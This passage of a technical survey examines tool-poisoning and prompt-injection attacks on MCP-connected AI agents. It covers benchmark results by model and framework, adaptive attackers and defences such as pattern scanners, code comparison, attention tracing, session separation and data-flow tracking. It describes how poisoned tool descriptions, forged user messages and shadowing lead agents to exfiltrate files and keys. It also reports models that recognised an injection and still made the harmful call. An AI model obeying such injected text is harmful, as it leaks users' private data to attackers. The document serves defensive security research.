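The same runs will usually produce a lower rate at each later point. The rate also depends on which runs researchers count as valid. If a provider's filter blocks a conversation before the model answers, they can count that run as a failed attack or leave it out.

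### The first benchmarks

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the first large benchmark (a standard set of tests) for tool poisoning. It contains 1,348 malicious test cases based on 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools in total. Each case adds a poisoned tool to a server's list and gives the model an ordinary request. An attack counts as successful if the model writes a call that would use one of the server's legitimate tools for the attacker's purpose, though the test doesn't run the call.

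Across 20 model settings, the average attack success rate was 36.5 percent. OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest rate, at 72.8 percent, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was close to the average at 34.3 percent. Attacks that changed an argument in a call the user wanted, such as the recipient of an email, worked better (46.7 percent) than attacks that used a related request to trigger an extra call (26.7 percent). Models rarely refused explicitly, and even Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which refused most often, did so in less than 3 percent of cases. In most failed attacks, the model ignored the malicious text, but in 18.9 percent it called the poisoned tool itself. Wang and colleagues counted these calls as failures, as did Li and colleagues in their later tests of implicit tool poisoning.

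All of these models are now old, so the figures mainly show how exposed agents were when MCP was spreading. A version listed by Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, uses another model to judge success, so its results may not be directly comparable with the originals.

*MCP Security Bench*, also from 2025, covered more of the process. Zhang and colleagues attacked ten models through tool names, descriptions, arguments and results, in 2,000 test cases. They ran real tools and then inspected the workspace, for example to see whether a file had changed. The average success rate was 40.35 percent, but this is a plain average over 12 attack types with very different rates:

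| Attack | Average success |
|---|---|
| An argument requests information the tool doesn't need | 76.5% |
| A tool result pretends to come from the user | 45.7% |
| A tool result contains a false error message with instructions | 39.2% |
| A tool description contains instructions | 20.2% |
| A document retrieved by an honest tool contains instructions | 20.0% |
| Description and false user message combined | 56.1% |

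The average depends on the mix of attacks. GPT-5 supplied unneeded arguments in 98.75 percent of cases, but attacks using false user messages succeeded against it in only 0.33 percent. The highest rate, for unneeded arguments, is less alarming than it looks because the benchmark's example of such an argument is the name of the language model.

Poisoned descriptions succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 61.8 percent of the time in *MCPTox* but 2.6 percent of the time in *MCP Security Bench*. The two benchmarks used different attack texts and tasks, and only *MCP Security Bench* required an actual change in the workspace, so neither rate is a general measure of the model's vulnerability to tool poisoning.

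### Tests with real execution and a recording server

Shaikh and Montaruli published a much larger study in November 2026, based on tests they ran in July. They used 11 frameworks, plus OpenAI's programming interface on its own as a baseline, and counted all 12 as frameworks. Combining these with 18 models and 45 attack scenarios gave 9,720 tests. A typical one went like this:

1. The framework connected to an honest server, which had tools for handling files and making web requests, and to a malicious server with a poisoned tool.
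2. The researchers put a file containing a unique secret in the shared workspace.
3. The model received a harmless request from the user.
4. The framework ran the tool calls that the model requested.
5. A separate web server, playing the attacker's computer, recorded every request that reached it.

The researchers then checked the conversation and the servers' logs for calls that served the attack. Of the 9,720 tests, 237 ended in errors and 268 were skipped, mostly because four frameworks didn't support GPT-5.5. That left 2,113 successful attacks and 7,102 failures:

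2,113 / (2,113 + 7,102) = 2,113 / 9,215 = 22.9 percent

The successes fall into three tiers of evidence.

| Strongest evidence of success | Tests | Share of successes | Share of valid tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework dispatched a call that served the attack | 1,371 | 64.9% | 14.9% |
| The recording server received a request without the secret | 487 | 23.0% | 5.3% |
| The recording server received the secret | 255 | 12.1% | 2.8% |

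Counting only confirmed theft would therefore cut the rate from 22.9 to 2.8 percent, but that would understate the danger. In 1,067 of the tests in the top row, the model sent its call to one of the malicious server's own tools. That server logged the call and returned a dummy answer without contacting the recording server. A real attacker who ran the malicious server would have received whatever the call contained. In another 290 tests, the model opened the planted file but sent nothing.

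In a second full run, the overall rate differed by only 0.1 percentage points, and 93.5 percent of individual tests had the same outcome as in the first. The researchers also checked 1,259 conversations by hand.

### Differences between models

The choice of model mattered more than the choice of framework.

| Developer | Attack success rate by model |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5: 0.4%; Opus 4.8: 1.5%; Sonnet 5: 1.9%; Haiku 4.5: 12.5%; Sonnet 4.5: 14.5% |
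| DeepSeek | R1: 3.6%; V3.2: 44.0% |
| Google | Gemma 3 27B: 4.1% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 12.4%; gpt-oss-120b: 38.1% |
| Mistral | Large 2: 21.6%; Ministral 3 14B: 34.3%; Large 3: 43.7% |
| Zhipu | GLM-5: 24.3% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout: 28.1%; Llama 4 Maverick: 44.1% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3-Next-80B: 29.8% |
| Amazon | Nova Pro: 49.7% |

Refusals had become much more common in at least some models. Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused in 223 of its 530 valid tests, citing the poisoned description each time. Nova Pro, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2 complied without any sign of recognizing an attack.

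Recognizing an attack didn't always prevent it. Only ten attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5, but in four of them the model identified the text as a prompt injection and still made the harmful call. A host that checked the model's answer for warnings, but didn't check its tool calls, would have wrongly treated these four attacks as failed.

A model can also score low because it fails to make tool calls, rather than because it resists the attack. DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.6 percent here but 70.9 percent in *MCPTox*. In nine of the 12 frameworks, its success rate didn't vary, and neither did Gemma 3's. That would be expected if the two models rarely managed to make tool calls in those frameworks. Shaikh and Montaruli didn't measure how often models completed the same tasks without an attack, so their data can't rule this out.

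Errors make little difference to the overall attack success rate, which would be 22.4 percent if every error counted as a failed attack and 24.9 percent if every error counted as a success. They matter more for Claude Fable 5, because its provider's content filter blocked the conversation in at least 68 tests before the model produced anything. Its rate stays at 0.4 percent if those tests count as failed attacks and rises to 13.5 percent if they count as successes. Counting them as failed attacks is more sensible because the filter stopped the attack, although it also blocked the user's harmless request.

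### Rates by type of attack

The 45 scenarios fall into 14 classes. The number of tests in each class shows how many scenarios it contained.

| Class | Scenarios | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter binding | 1 | 51.9% |
| Tool poisoning through descriptions | 26 | 27.2% |
| Confused deputy | 3 | 25.7% |
| Annotation injection | 1 | 24.3% |
| Long-context dilution | 1 | 24.2% |
| Streaming injection | 1 | 22.5% |
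| Cross-phase persistence | 1 | 18.2% |
| Semantic shadowing | 1 | 13.9% |
| Cross-agent injection | 1 | 13.3% |
| Memory poisoning | 5 | 11.5% |
| Notification injection | 1 | 10.0% |
| Dynamic registration | 1 | 3.8% |
| Authority spoofing | 1 | 3.3% |
| Unicode encoding | 1 | 0.0% |

Eleven classes, including those with the highest and lowest rates, were tested with only one scenario each. A differently worded attack might have changed any of their rates substantially. The 27.2 percent rate for poisoned descriptions is much better supported, since it comes from 26 scenarios and 5,359 valid tests.

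Some scenarios also tested less than their labels suggest. The streaming, notification, dynamic registration and semantic shadowing scenarios used descriptions that mentioned these mechanisms but didn't test the mechanisms themselves. For instance, the 10.0 percent for notification injection measures how models respond to a claim about notifications, not whether a malicious MCP notification works.

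### Why most frameworks had similar rates

Nine of the 12 frameworks had success rates between 23.4 and 26.1 percent. One of the nine was the baseline, OpenAI's interface with no framework, at 25.3 percent, so adding one of the other eight made almost no difference on average.

None of the nine frameworks was clearly safer across all models, but a developer who has already chosen a model might still see a real difference between frameworks. The gap between the best and worst framework was about 10 percentage points for a typical model and 36.5 for Llama 4 Maverick.

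The other three frameworks had unusual rates for reasons unrelated to checking descriptions:

- **AG2 (4.6 percent).** Models still requested harmful calls, but AG2 rarely completed the call that would have sent data out. The recording server never received anything from it. Since the study has no results for harmless tasks, AG2 may also have failed to complete calls that users wanted.
- **Pydantic AI (16.6 percent).** It refuses to load two tools with the same name, which stopped 250 tests before the model read anything. Without those tests, its rate would be 123 out of 492, or 25 percent, much like the main group's.
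- **smolagents (34.4 percent).** It shows tools to the model as Python functions and has the model write code to call them. The researchers suggest that safety training based on ordinary tool definitions works less well in this format.

The test setup may have made some of the other frameworks look more vulnerable than they are. In fourteen scenarios, the malicious tool had the same name as a legitimate one. For five frameworks, the researchers' connecting code merged the two tool lists and kept the malicious definition, because the framework's adapter would otherwise have failed or dropped one of the tools. In normal use, some of those attacks might never have reached the model.

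Shaikh and Montaruli also read the code of all 11 frameworks and found where each one passes a tool's description into the model's input. None of the frameworks inspected the description's content there. None looked for instructions, encoded text or web addresses, limited the description's length, or compared a new definition with the previous one. Agno can ask the user to confirm a call, smolagents can run code in a sandbox, and Pydantic AI checks that a schema has the right structure, but none of these features checks the description's wording.

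The researchers conclude that all the resistance they observed came from the models, apart from incidental effects such as those in AG2 and Pydantic AI. Their conclusion applies to code libraries and may not apply to finished applications. Huang and colleagues got different results from Claude Sonnet 4.5 in different hosts, even though five of the seven hosts they tested did no static checks on tool definitions. A host's instructions to the model, its limits on file access and its approval screens can all affect the outcome.

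### What fixed, single-turn tests leave out

All 45 scenarios were based on published techniques, and every model faced the same ones. A developer could have trained its model on similar examples, and a low rate would then partly reflect familiarity with known attacks. The attacker also couldn't revise a description after it failed. Claude Fable 5's 0.4 percent rate is therefore good evidence of how it handles known attacks, but weaker evidence of how it would handle new ones.

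Each test also consisted of a single user request, whereas a real conversation can go on for hours, and text from one task can affect a later one. In *MCP-SafetyBench*, Zong, Shen and colleagues (2026) ran multi-turn tests with real MCP servers and 20 types of attack, in areas such as financial analysis and web search. They found that every model they tested was vulnerable and that there was a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

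### Attackers who adapt

The best recent evidence on adaptive attackers comes from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models. These tests place attacks in tool results, such as emails and web pages, so they provide only indirect evidence about tool definitions. An attack's success in tool results doesn't predict its success in tool definitions. When Wang and colleagues took attack texts from InjecAgent, a benchmark for injection in tool results, and put them in tool descriptions, the attacks succeeded 0.1 percent of the time on Qwen3-8B with reasoning. Texts they wrote specifically for descriptions succeeded 41.8 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues suggest that a tool result stands out because it is the newest text in the model's input, while a description is one of many.

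In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports two very different sets of results. One comes from a fixed benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, made up of 1,804 attacks that had worked on several models in public competitions. Dziemian and colleagues' *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an earlier paper on these competitions, found that an attack's broad strategy made little difference to its success rate, which was 3.4 percent each for commands to override the rules, instructions buried in legitimate content, and impersonation of the user or an authority.

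An attacker succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.1 percent of the time with one attempt and 1.0 percent of the time with 15. In the tool-use scenarios, no attack on it succeeded within 15 attempts. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 9.2 percent of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer, and between 24 and 53 percent of the time against most others.

An attack that almost always fails on a single attempt is more likely to succeed when it is repeated. Against Claude Opus 5, the measured success rate was 0.4 percent for a single attempt and 4.8 percent for at least one success in 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the rate for 15 would be 1 − 0.996¹⁵, or 5.8 percent.

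The second set of results comes from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then ran it against newer ones on the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each scenario. The table gives results with reasoning turned on. The probes are an extra safeguard that checks tool results for injected instructions.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with any success | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios with any success, with probes |
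|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 31 of 40 | 2.42% | 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 resisted nearly every attack in the fixed benchmark, but the trained attacker eventually succeeded in more than three-quarters of its scenarios. Most real attackers would have a harder time, since they don't know the exact task in advance and 200 attempts might attract attention. But Shade didn't adapt to the new models, and an attacker who could practise on Fable 5.1 might do better. The probes helped a great deal, but Anthropic says they inspect tool results, so they may not protect against a poisoned definition.

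Results from adaptive attacks can also change when the test changes. In its July 2026 system card for Opus 5, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 0.56 percent for that model with reasoning, and at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios. The later card's rate for the same model is nearly five times as high.

The July card also reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when Anthropic's strongest safeguards were on. Without the safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of them. The attacker had ten attempts at each scenario, so the zero is impressive for that set of attacks, but it doesn't establish that new ones would fail. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treated the result as a possible solution, while noting that OpenAI had earlier admitted prompt injection might never be fully solved.

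### Does following instructions well make a model more vulnerable?

*MCPTox* and *MCP Security Bench*, both from 2025, conclude that more capable models tend to be easier to attack because they are better at following instructions. Some results support this. In *MCPTox*, turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B from 14.0 to 41.8 percent. In *MCP Security Bench*, DeepSeek-V3.1 completed the most user tasks and also had the highest attack success rate.

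This pattern arises partly because an attacker who wants a file changed needs a model that can use the file tool, so a model that often fails at tool calls will also fail at harmful ones. GPT-5 is one exception to the pattern. It completed almost as many user tasks as DeepSeek-V3.1 (84 percent compared with 86 percent), but attacks on it succeeded much less often (37 percent compared with 61 percent).

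In the 2026 study, Anthropic's three newer models had rates below 2 percent, compared with 12.5 and 14.5 percent for its two older ones. Mistral's rate doubled from 21.6 percent for Large 2 to 43.7 percent for Large 3, which was also more vulnerable than the much smaller Ministral 3. Anthropic's falling rates suggest that greater capability alone does not make models more vulnerable.

Shaikh and Montaruli think the main cause is how much each company invests in safety training. This is plausible, but they didn't measure investment, and their sample was small, with five models from one company and three from another. Results also vary between tests. Fable 5 did better than Sonnet 5 in the 2026 study (0.4 percent compared with 1.9 percent) but far worse against Shade (9.70 percent compared with 0.3 percent). The two tests used different attacks in different places, so a model's ranking in one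 may not hold in the other.

All these results better fit the narrower claim that a model's skill with tools determines how much it can do for an attacker once it accepts a malicious instruction, and that training can greatly reduce how often it accepts one.

### Could agents always be vulnerable?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that some attacks will remain possible however good models become. They start from contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It holds that whether information should be passed on depends on the context, including who sends it, who receives it and under what conditions. For example, a hospital may send a patient's records to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

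An agent often has to judge the context from text that other people wrote. The invoice scenario described by Microsoft shows the difficulty. A tool's description asks for thirty unpaid invoices, supposedly for a fraud check. If the company has agreed to such a check, the agent should send them. If an attacker wrote the same words, it shouldn't. The argument then runs as follows:

1. In both cases, the agent has exactly the same information.
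2. It must therefore send the invoices with the same probability, *p*, in both.
3. In the malicious case, the attack succeeds with probability *p*.
4. In the honest case, the agent wrongly blocks the request with probability 1 − *p*.
5. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50 percent or more.

An agent that let through only 2 percent of such attacks would also block 98 percent of the honest requests that looked identical. Training couldn't change this, because nothing in the model's input distinguishes the two cases.

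The reasoning is valid, but it applies only where an honest request and an attack look identical to the agent. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state this condition clearly and don't claim to prove that such pairs exist in every deployment. If the host keeps a reliable record of which data each supplier may receive, or asks the analyst, the agent can tell them apart and the theorem no longer applies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that attackers can invent unlimited contexts, while each verification method covers only some of them. That is a reasonable prediction about very autonomous agents, but it isn't part of the proof. Shaikh and Montaruli cite the paper as an impossibility result, which makes it sound more general than it is.

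Many poisoned definitions don't create this dilemma. A calculator doesn't need an SSH key to add two numbers, so an agent can always refuse to give it one without blocking anything it needs. The theorem also treats the two errors alike, but a user may accept some blocked legitimate requests to avoid a stolen password. The theorem's practical importance depends on how often legitimate tools make requests that an attacker could copy word for word, which nobody has measured.

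In the paper's experiments, the target was an email assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose user had asked it only to read or summarize messages. A second model wrote emails intended to make the assistant send a reply, revising them after each failure. It succeeded in 96.7 percent of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67 percent for the original emails. Many of the successful emails created a false context with a forged earlier message in which the user appeared to give permission. The same emails succeeded 63.3 percent of the time on GPT-5.4 and 92.6 percent on Gemini 3 Pro.

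The setup favoured the attacker because the attacking model could read the assistant's system prompt, and because that prompt told the assistant not to ask the user whether to send an email. If the host had allowed the question, the assistant could have exposed the forgery by asking it. The harm was also mild, since any call to the email tool counted as a successful attack.

Another experiment in the paper suggests that clearer instructions from the user can help. A colleague's email combined a task the assistant was allowed to do with a request to contact someone outside the organization, which the user hadn't approved. GPT-5.4 contacted the outsider in 34 percent of scenarios and GPT-5.2 in 65 percent. When the user's instructions stated that outside communication needed approval, the rates fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and 12 percent for GPT-5.2.

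## Checking definitions and limiting what a misled model can do

A host can defend against a poisoned definition by checking it before the model reads it, or by limiting what the model's tool calls can do afterwards. A check works only if it recognizes the attack. A limit, such as a rule that no tool may open the user's SSH key, still works if the attack goes undetected, but it also blocks legitimate requests to do the same thing.

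Pinning and signing let the host check whether a definition has changed and who signed it, but not whether its contents are harmful. To judge the contents, the host needs either a list of suspicious patterns or some other evidence of what the tool does.

### Scanning descriptions for suspicious wording

After finding no framework that inspected tool descriptions, Shaikh and Montaruli wrote a simple scanner to see how much inspection would help. It runs when a server first sends its tools, and it takes almost no compute because it uses fixed text patterns rather than a language model. They tested it on their 45 attack scenarios and on 125 benign descriptions from ten MCP servers, including GitHub's.

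| Reason for flagging a description | Attack scenarios rejected | Honest descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A command that mentions a tool or web address | 20 of 45 | 6 of 125 |
| Encoded text | 0 of 45 | 1 of 125 |
| More than 500 characters | 2 of 45 | 3 of 125 |
| Any of these | 20 of 45 (44.4%) | 9 of 125 (7.2%) |

The check for commands caught every attack that the three checks detected, and the other two only added three false alarms. A length limit also conflicts with Anthropic's advice to write at least three or four sentences about each tool.

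Six of the nine honest descriptions the scanner flagged mentioned another tool on the same server, for example to recommend `read_text_file` instead. This guidance is useful but looks much like shadowing. Of the 25 scenarios the scanner missed, some had instructions outside the description, such as in a tool's result, and others used wording that the patterns didn't cover.

False alarms become a bigger problem when attacks are rare. Suppose a directory has 10,000 descriptions, 1 percent of them malicious, and the scanner performs as it did in the test:

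100 malicious descriptions × 44.4% ≈ 44 true alarms

9,900 honest descriptions × 7.2% ≈ 713 false alarms

Only about one alarm in 17 would be real, and the scanner would miss the other 56 malicious descriptions. If only 0.1 percent of descriptions were malicious, the scanner would raise about four true alarms and 719 false ones.

These shares of malicious descriptions are invented. The 44.4 percent is a rate per scenario, and the rate per description could be different. The 45 scenarios contained 95 descriptions, and Shaikh and Montaruli counted a scenario as rejected if the scanner flagged any of its descriptions.

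A directory's staff could read 757 flagged descriptions, but a user with 50 honest tools would get three or four false alarms and might soon dismiss every warning. The scanner is therefore more useful for choosing which descriptions to review closely than for blocking tools automatically.

### Comparing a description with the tool's code

A reviewer who can see the code has better evidence than the wording alone. Song, Dai and Tao (2026), in *Aligning Tool Descriptions and Implementations to Detect Prompt Injections in LLM Agents*, proposed a check in two steps:

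1. A language model reads the tool's name, its code and any helper functions, and writes a summary of what the code does. It doesn't rely on the description at this stage.
2. The model compares the summary with the description. If the description includes an action or requirement that the code doesn't support, the check reports a mismatch and gives a reason.

For a legitimate weather tool, the summary and description would both cover looking up a city's weather. If the description also included an instruction to open a password file first, nothing in the code would match it.

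The researchers tested the method on 503 tools, 126 of which had honest descriptions. They had inserted malicious instructions into the descriptions of the other 377 without changing the code. The table compares the method with detectors that read only the description.

| Detector | Accuracy | Poisoned tools missed | Honest tools flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison with code, using Qwen3-14B | 93.8% | 3.5% | 12.7% |
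| Comparison with code, using Qwen3-8B | 92.1% | 7.4% | 9.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, asked to find injected instructions | 77.1% | 0.0% | 91.3% |
| PromptArmor, which also asks a model to find them | 54.1% | 60.7% | 1.6% |
| DataSentinel, small version | 47.5% | 65.3% | 14.3% |
| DataSentinel, large version | 43.5% | 75.1% | 0.8% |
| Filter for improbable text | 14.3% | 100.0% | 0.0% |

DataSentinel is a detector trained against an adapting attacker. The last filter missed every attack because the malicious instructions were in fluent English.

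The two Qwen3-8B rows make the fairest comparison, since they use the same model. Without the code, the model flagged nearly everything, including 91.3 percent of the honest tools, but that figure fell to 9.5 percent when it could see the code, and it still caught most of the attacks. Seeing the code helped, although the prompts also differed.

A detector that flagged every tool would have scored about 75 percent on this set, which makes the 93.8 percent accuracy less impressive. The error rates in the table are also approximate. The paper's review of Qwen3-14B's individual mistakes lists 16 missed attacks (4.2 percent) and 15 false alarms (11.9 percent), and only these counts match the overall accuracy.

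In the imaginary directory of 10,000 descriptions, the method would catch about 96 of the 100 malicious ones but also flag more than a thousand honest ones. The real number of false alarms might be lower, because 14 of the 15 in the test occurred when the simplified code did less than its description stated. That should happen less often with finished software.

Accuracy depends heavily on the checking model. Phi-4 flagged 31 percent of the legitimate tools, while Mistral-7B missed more than half of the poisoned ones. Vicuna-7B missed 98.1 percent, partly because some tools were too long for it to process. The text being checked can also manipulate the checking model. In two cases, injected instructions disrupted Qwen3-14B so much that it returned no valid answer. Song and colleagues counted these as missed attacks, but a host could treat an invalid answer as a reason to withhold the tool.

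The method requires the host to have the tool's code, which the operator of a remote server normally keeps private. Even if the operator publishes the code, the server may run something else. The method also assumes that the code is benign. A tool that openly describes a harmful action and then carries it out would pass, because its description matches its code. The tests didn't cover cases like postmark-mcp, whose code did something harmful that its description left out.

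### Tracing what influenced a call

A host can also look for signs of poisoning after the model has read the definitions and requested a call, but before the host runs that call. *MindGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this by examining the model's attention, the numerical weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes when the model produces the next one.

Suppose the user asks for a list of files, but a poisoned calculator description makes the model open a private key instead. MindGuard would proceed like this:

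1. It divides the model's input into the user's request, each tool's definition and any earlier results. It divides the call into the tool's name and the arguments.
2. It measures how much attention links each part of the call to each part of the input, after removing tokens that attract attention whatever they mean.
3. For every tool that the model didn't call, it calculates a ratio:

   α = w(uncalled tool) ÷ [w(user's request) + w(called tool)]

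Here w is the strength of the link to that part of the input.
4. If α exceeds a chosen threshold, it blocks the call and names the uncalled tool as the likely source.

In the example, the calculator would have an unusually strong link to a call that opens a file. This makes the method suitable for implicit poisoning, in which the malicious tool never runs.

The researchers tested MindGuard with small open models from the Qwen, Phi, Mistral and Gemma families, on cases from *MCPTox*, which an overlapping team had created. Their headline result is an average precision of 94 to 99 percent when the normal calls came from conversations with no poisoned tools. Average precision summarizes the trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. It was 82 to 98 percent in a harder test, where the normal calls also had a poisoned description in the input. When MindGuard detected an attack,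 it identified the right tool in at least 95 percent of cases.

The threshold determines how many false alarms the user sees. For Qwen3-8B without reasoning, the check caught 97.1 percent of poisoned calls and flagged 13.1 percent of normal ones in the harder test at a threshold of 0.5. At a threshold of 0.9, it caught 91.2 percent of poisoned calls and flagged 0.9 percent of normal ones. These detection rates come from just 68 poisoned calls. The check took less than a second.

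MindGuard's main limitation is that it needs the model's internal attention weights, which companies don't normally provide through their programming interfaces. Model providers and organizations that run open models could use the check, but the developer of an ordinary host that uses a commercial model could not.

The formula also treats strong influence from an uncalled tool as suspicious, so it might flag legitimate guidance, such as a database tool's advice to use another server's `write_file` tool. The researchers argue that an attacker would struggle to mislead a model without attracting its attention, but they acknowledge that they have not proved this.

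### Separating servers and restricting access

Limits on what a model can do don't depend on anyone recognizing a malicious description. Suppose a user has a company email server, a file tool built into the host, and a weather server written by a stranger. The host could put the weather server in one session and the other two tools in another. The model that reads the stranger's description would then have no access to email or files, which prevents both data theft and shadowing.

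The user loses some convenience because the model can no longer look up a forecast and email it in a single task. The host could copy the forecast between sessions, but any text it copied might contain an injected instruction. It would be safer to copy only the temperature, after checking that it is a number.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) uses machine-checked proofs to show that the timing of a restriction matters. The paper models agents that fix a plan before reading untrusted content, and it counts an agent as secure if injections cause no leaks beyond those the plan would allow. An agent meets this standard if every tool an injection could call is permanently withdrawn no later than the first untrusted read, provided that each injection causes only one call. If the agent withdraws its sending tool only after reading a malicious email and a secret, the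 model can send the secret before the withdrawal.

Dongol's main results don't cover tool poisoning, but the same reasoning suggests that a host should withdraw risky tools before it loads definitions from an untrusted server. A host that loads every definition at the start would have to do this before the user asks a question, which amounts to giving the untrusted server a separate session. Withdrawing only that server's tools wouldn't prevent shadowing, because its text would stay in the model's input and the other servers' tools would still be available.

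**Least privilege** means giving each component only the access it needs for its job. *Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends comparing the permissions a tool requests with its described function and flagging any excess. Under this check, a weather server could contact its forecast provider, but a request to read the user's documents would be flagged.

The host's own tools need restrictions too. In the calculator attack, the model used Cursor to open the files, so restricting the calculator server's access would not have helped. Cursor would have needed a rule that limited both its file access and its shell commands to the project folder, since a model can often use shell commands to read files.

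Permission can be limited to a single message. In one of Dongol's examples, a user, Alice, approves a reply to an email, which allows the agent to use its sending tool once. If the approval covers any message, an injected instruction can make the agent send Alice's private data before it sends the reply, using up the approval. The monitoring software can prevent this when the approval covers only the exact reply she saw, because it then blocks a message containing anything else.

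A host can enforce some of these restrictions by running a local server in a sandbox that hides the user's files, with network rules that let the server contact only listed addresses. These measures limit the server's own code, but they don't remove malicious text from its definitions, and the model can still pass a private file to the server in a call. The network rules can then stop a local server from forwarding the file. They are much less useful against a malicious remote server, because the attacker receives the data as soon as the host makes the call.

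### Tracking where data may go

A more precise limit controls which data can go into which call. A host could apply it in four steps:

1. It labels each piece of data with its source and who may receive it. A bank statement might have the label "financial".
2. It keeps the label when software copies or combines the data, so a summary of the statement is also financial.
3. Before each call, it compares the labels on the arguments with the kinds of data that the tool may receive.
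4. If the tool isn't cleared for that data, the host blocks the call.

The second step is difficult in an ordinary host because the model reads private notes, web pages and tool descriptions together, and its output doesn't show which of them an argument came from. If the host treated every argument as containing everything the model has read, it would soon block most calls.

CaMeL, a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues, avoids this problem by having a model write a program. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, a planning model turns the user's request into a short program in restricted Python, without seeing emails or web pages. A second model extracts information from that untrusted content but can't choose tools. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each value with its source and permitted readers. A malicious email can therefore corrupt a value, such as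 a name or a date, but can't add a step to the program.

CaMeL is vulnerable when used with MCP because its planning model reads the tool definitions and treats them as trusted. Wang and colleagues give the example of a poisoned description with an instruction to send every email to the attacker. The planner writes the attacker's address into the program. CaMeL labels anything the planner writes as coming from the user, so the email passes a rule that recipients must come from the user. This worked example doesn't measure how often such attacks succeed, but it shows that tracking data doesn't help if the host labels the attacker's text as trusted.

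### Planning before reading any definitions

In another design, ACE, tool definitions are untrusted. Li, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *ACE*, prevent descriptions from influencing the overall plan by making the plan before any model reads them. With a request to summarize a document, ACE works like this:

1. A planning model reads only the user's request. It invents the tools it would like to have, such as `DocumentLoader` and `TextSummarizer`, and writes a short program that uses them.
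2. ACE looks for installed tools that can do these jobs. It first selects those with similar descriptions, and then a model judges each candidate separately, so one tool's description can't argue against choosing another.
3. It checks the data labels throughout the program. If a plan would send bank details to an email tool cleared only for personal data, for example, ACE rejects it before running anything. When several plans are acceptable, it prefers one that needs less access.
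4. It runs each tool in its own container, an isolated environment with only the permissions that the tool needs. It treats the results as data of a declared type and doesn't put them in a model's prompt.

The researchers tested ACE with all 1,054 attacks from InjecAgent, and none made it run an attacker's tool. Those attacks came through tool results, however, so the test doesn't measure ACE's resistance to poisoned definitions.

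A separate demonstration did involve a malicious description. A user wanted a taxi fare and had two tools, MetroHail and QuickRide. QuickRide's description included an instruction to leave MetroHail out of the plan. The attack worked against IsolateGPT, an earlier design that runs each tool in isolation but relies on tool descriptions when planning. It failed against ACE, whose planner never received the instruction. This is good evidence that ACE blocks such instructions, but it covers only one scenario.

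ACE completed 75.2 percent of the users' tasks in its best configuration, which used GPT-4o to plan and o3-mini to match the tools. It found the right tool in 82.1 percent of cases, and the tool ran successfully in 91.7 percent of those. When a single model did both jobs, completion ranged from 47.2 percent for GPT-4o to 67.8 percent for Qwen 2.5 72B.

An ordinary agent might also have failed some of these tasks, so the 75.2 percent doesn't show how many failures the defence caused. But planning without seeing the installed tools probably explains some of them, because an invented tool may have no close match or may expect different arguments. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) predicts that the penalty for using CaMeL will shrink as models get better at writing code and planning, and the same could be true of ACE.

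ACE still has to read descriptions when it matches tools, so a tool's author could get it into the plan by describing it attractively. The tool would then receive whatever data the plan allowed. Users also have to label their data sources correctly, because the checks can't detect a leak of data that nobody marked as sensitive.

### Applying the defences to the calculator attack

In the calculator attack, the model read a poisoned description, opened two private files and sent their contents to the calculator's server. The table shows what each defence could have stopped.

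| Defence | What it could stop | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern scanner | The model reading the description | The wording matches a pattern. |
| Comparison with code | The model reading the description | The reviewer has the code, which only adds two numbers. |
| MindGuard | The model opening the files | The host can inspect the model's attention. |
| Separate session | The model opening the files | The calculator's session has no file access. |
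| Restricted file access | The model opening the files | The rule covers every way to read them. |
| ACE | The model opening the files | The plan for a sum doesn't include reading files. |
| Data-flow rule | The host sending the contents to the calculator | The host has labelled the files as private and can track their contents. |
| Network rules | The server passing the contents to the attacker | The server is local. |
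| Sandbox around the server | None of these steps | The model delivers the contents to the server. |

MindGuard would have to catch the attack when the model opens the files. The later call is to the calculator, which is the poisoned tool, so its influence on that call would look normal.

Restricting file access is the most practical defence here, because few tasks require an SSH key and the rule would rarely inconvenience anyone. Microsoft's invoice scenario is harder to prevent, because the agent needs access to invoices for other work and the company has approved the outside service. Neither a restricted file tool nor a list of approved addresses would stop the theft. A data-flow rule could allow that service to receive a supplier's bank details but not invoices, though someone would have to write the rule in advance.

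### Which parts of an MCP system have few defences

*MCP-DPT* compares 13 defences, mostly products and open-source tools, with 49 attacks. It divides an MCP system into six layers where someone could add protection: the model, the host, the client, the server, the network connection, and the registries and other channels that distribute servers.

Eleven of the 13 defences cover tool poisoning, but they may not usually stop it. The paper counts an attack as covered if a defence could reasonably detect, block or limit it, and doesn't measure how often the defence succeeds. Shaikh and Montaruli's scanner could count as covering tool poisoning by that standard, even though it missed more than half of their scenarios.

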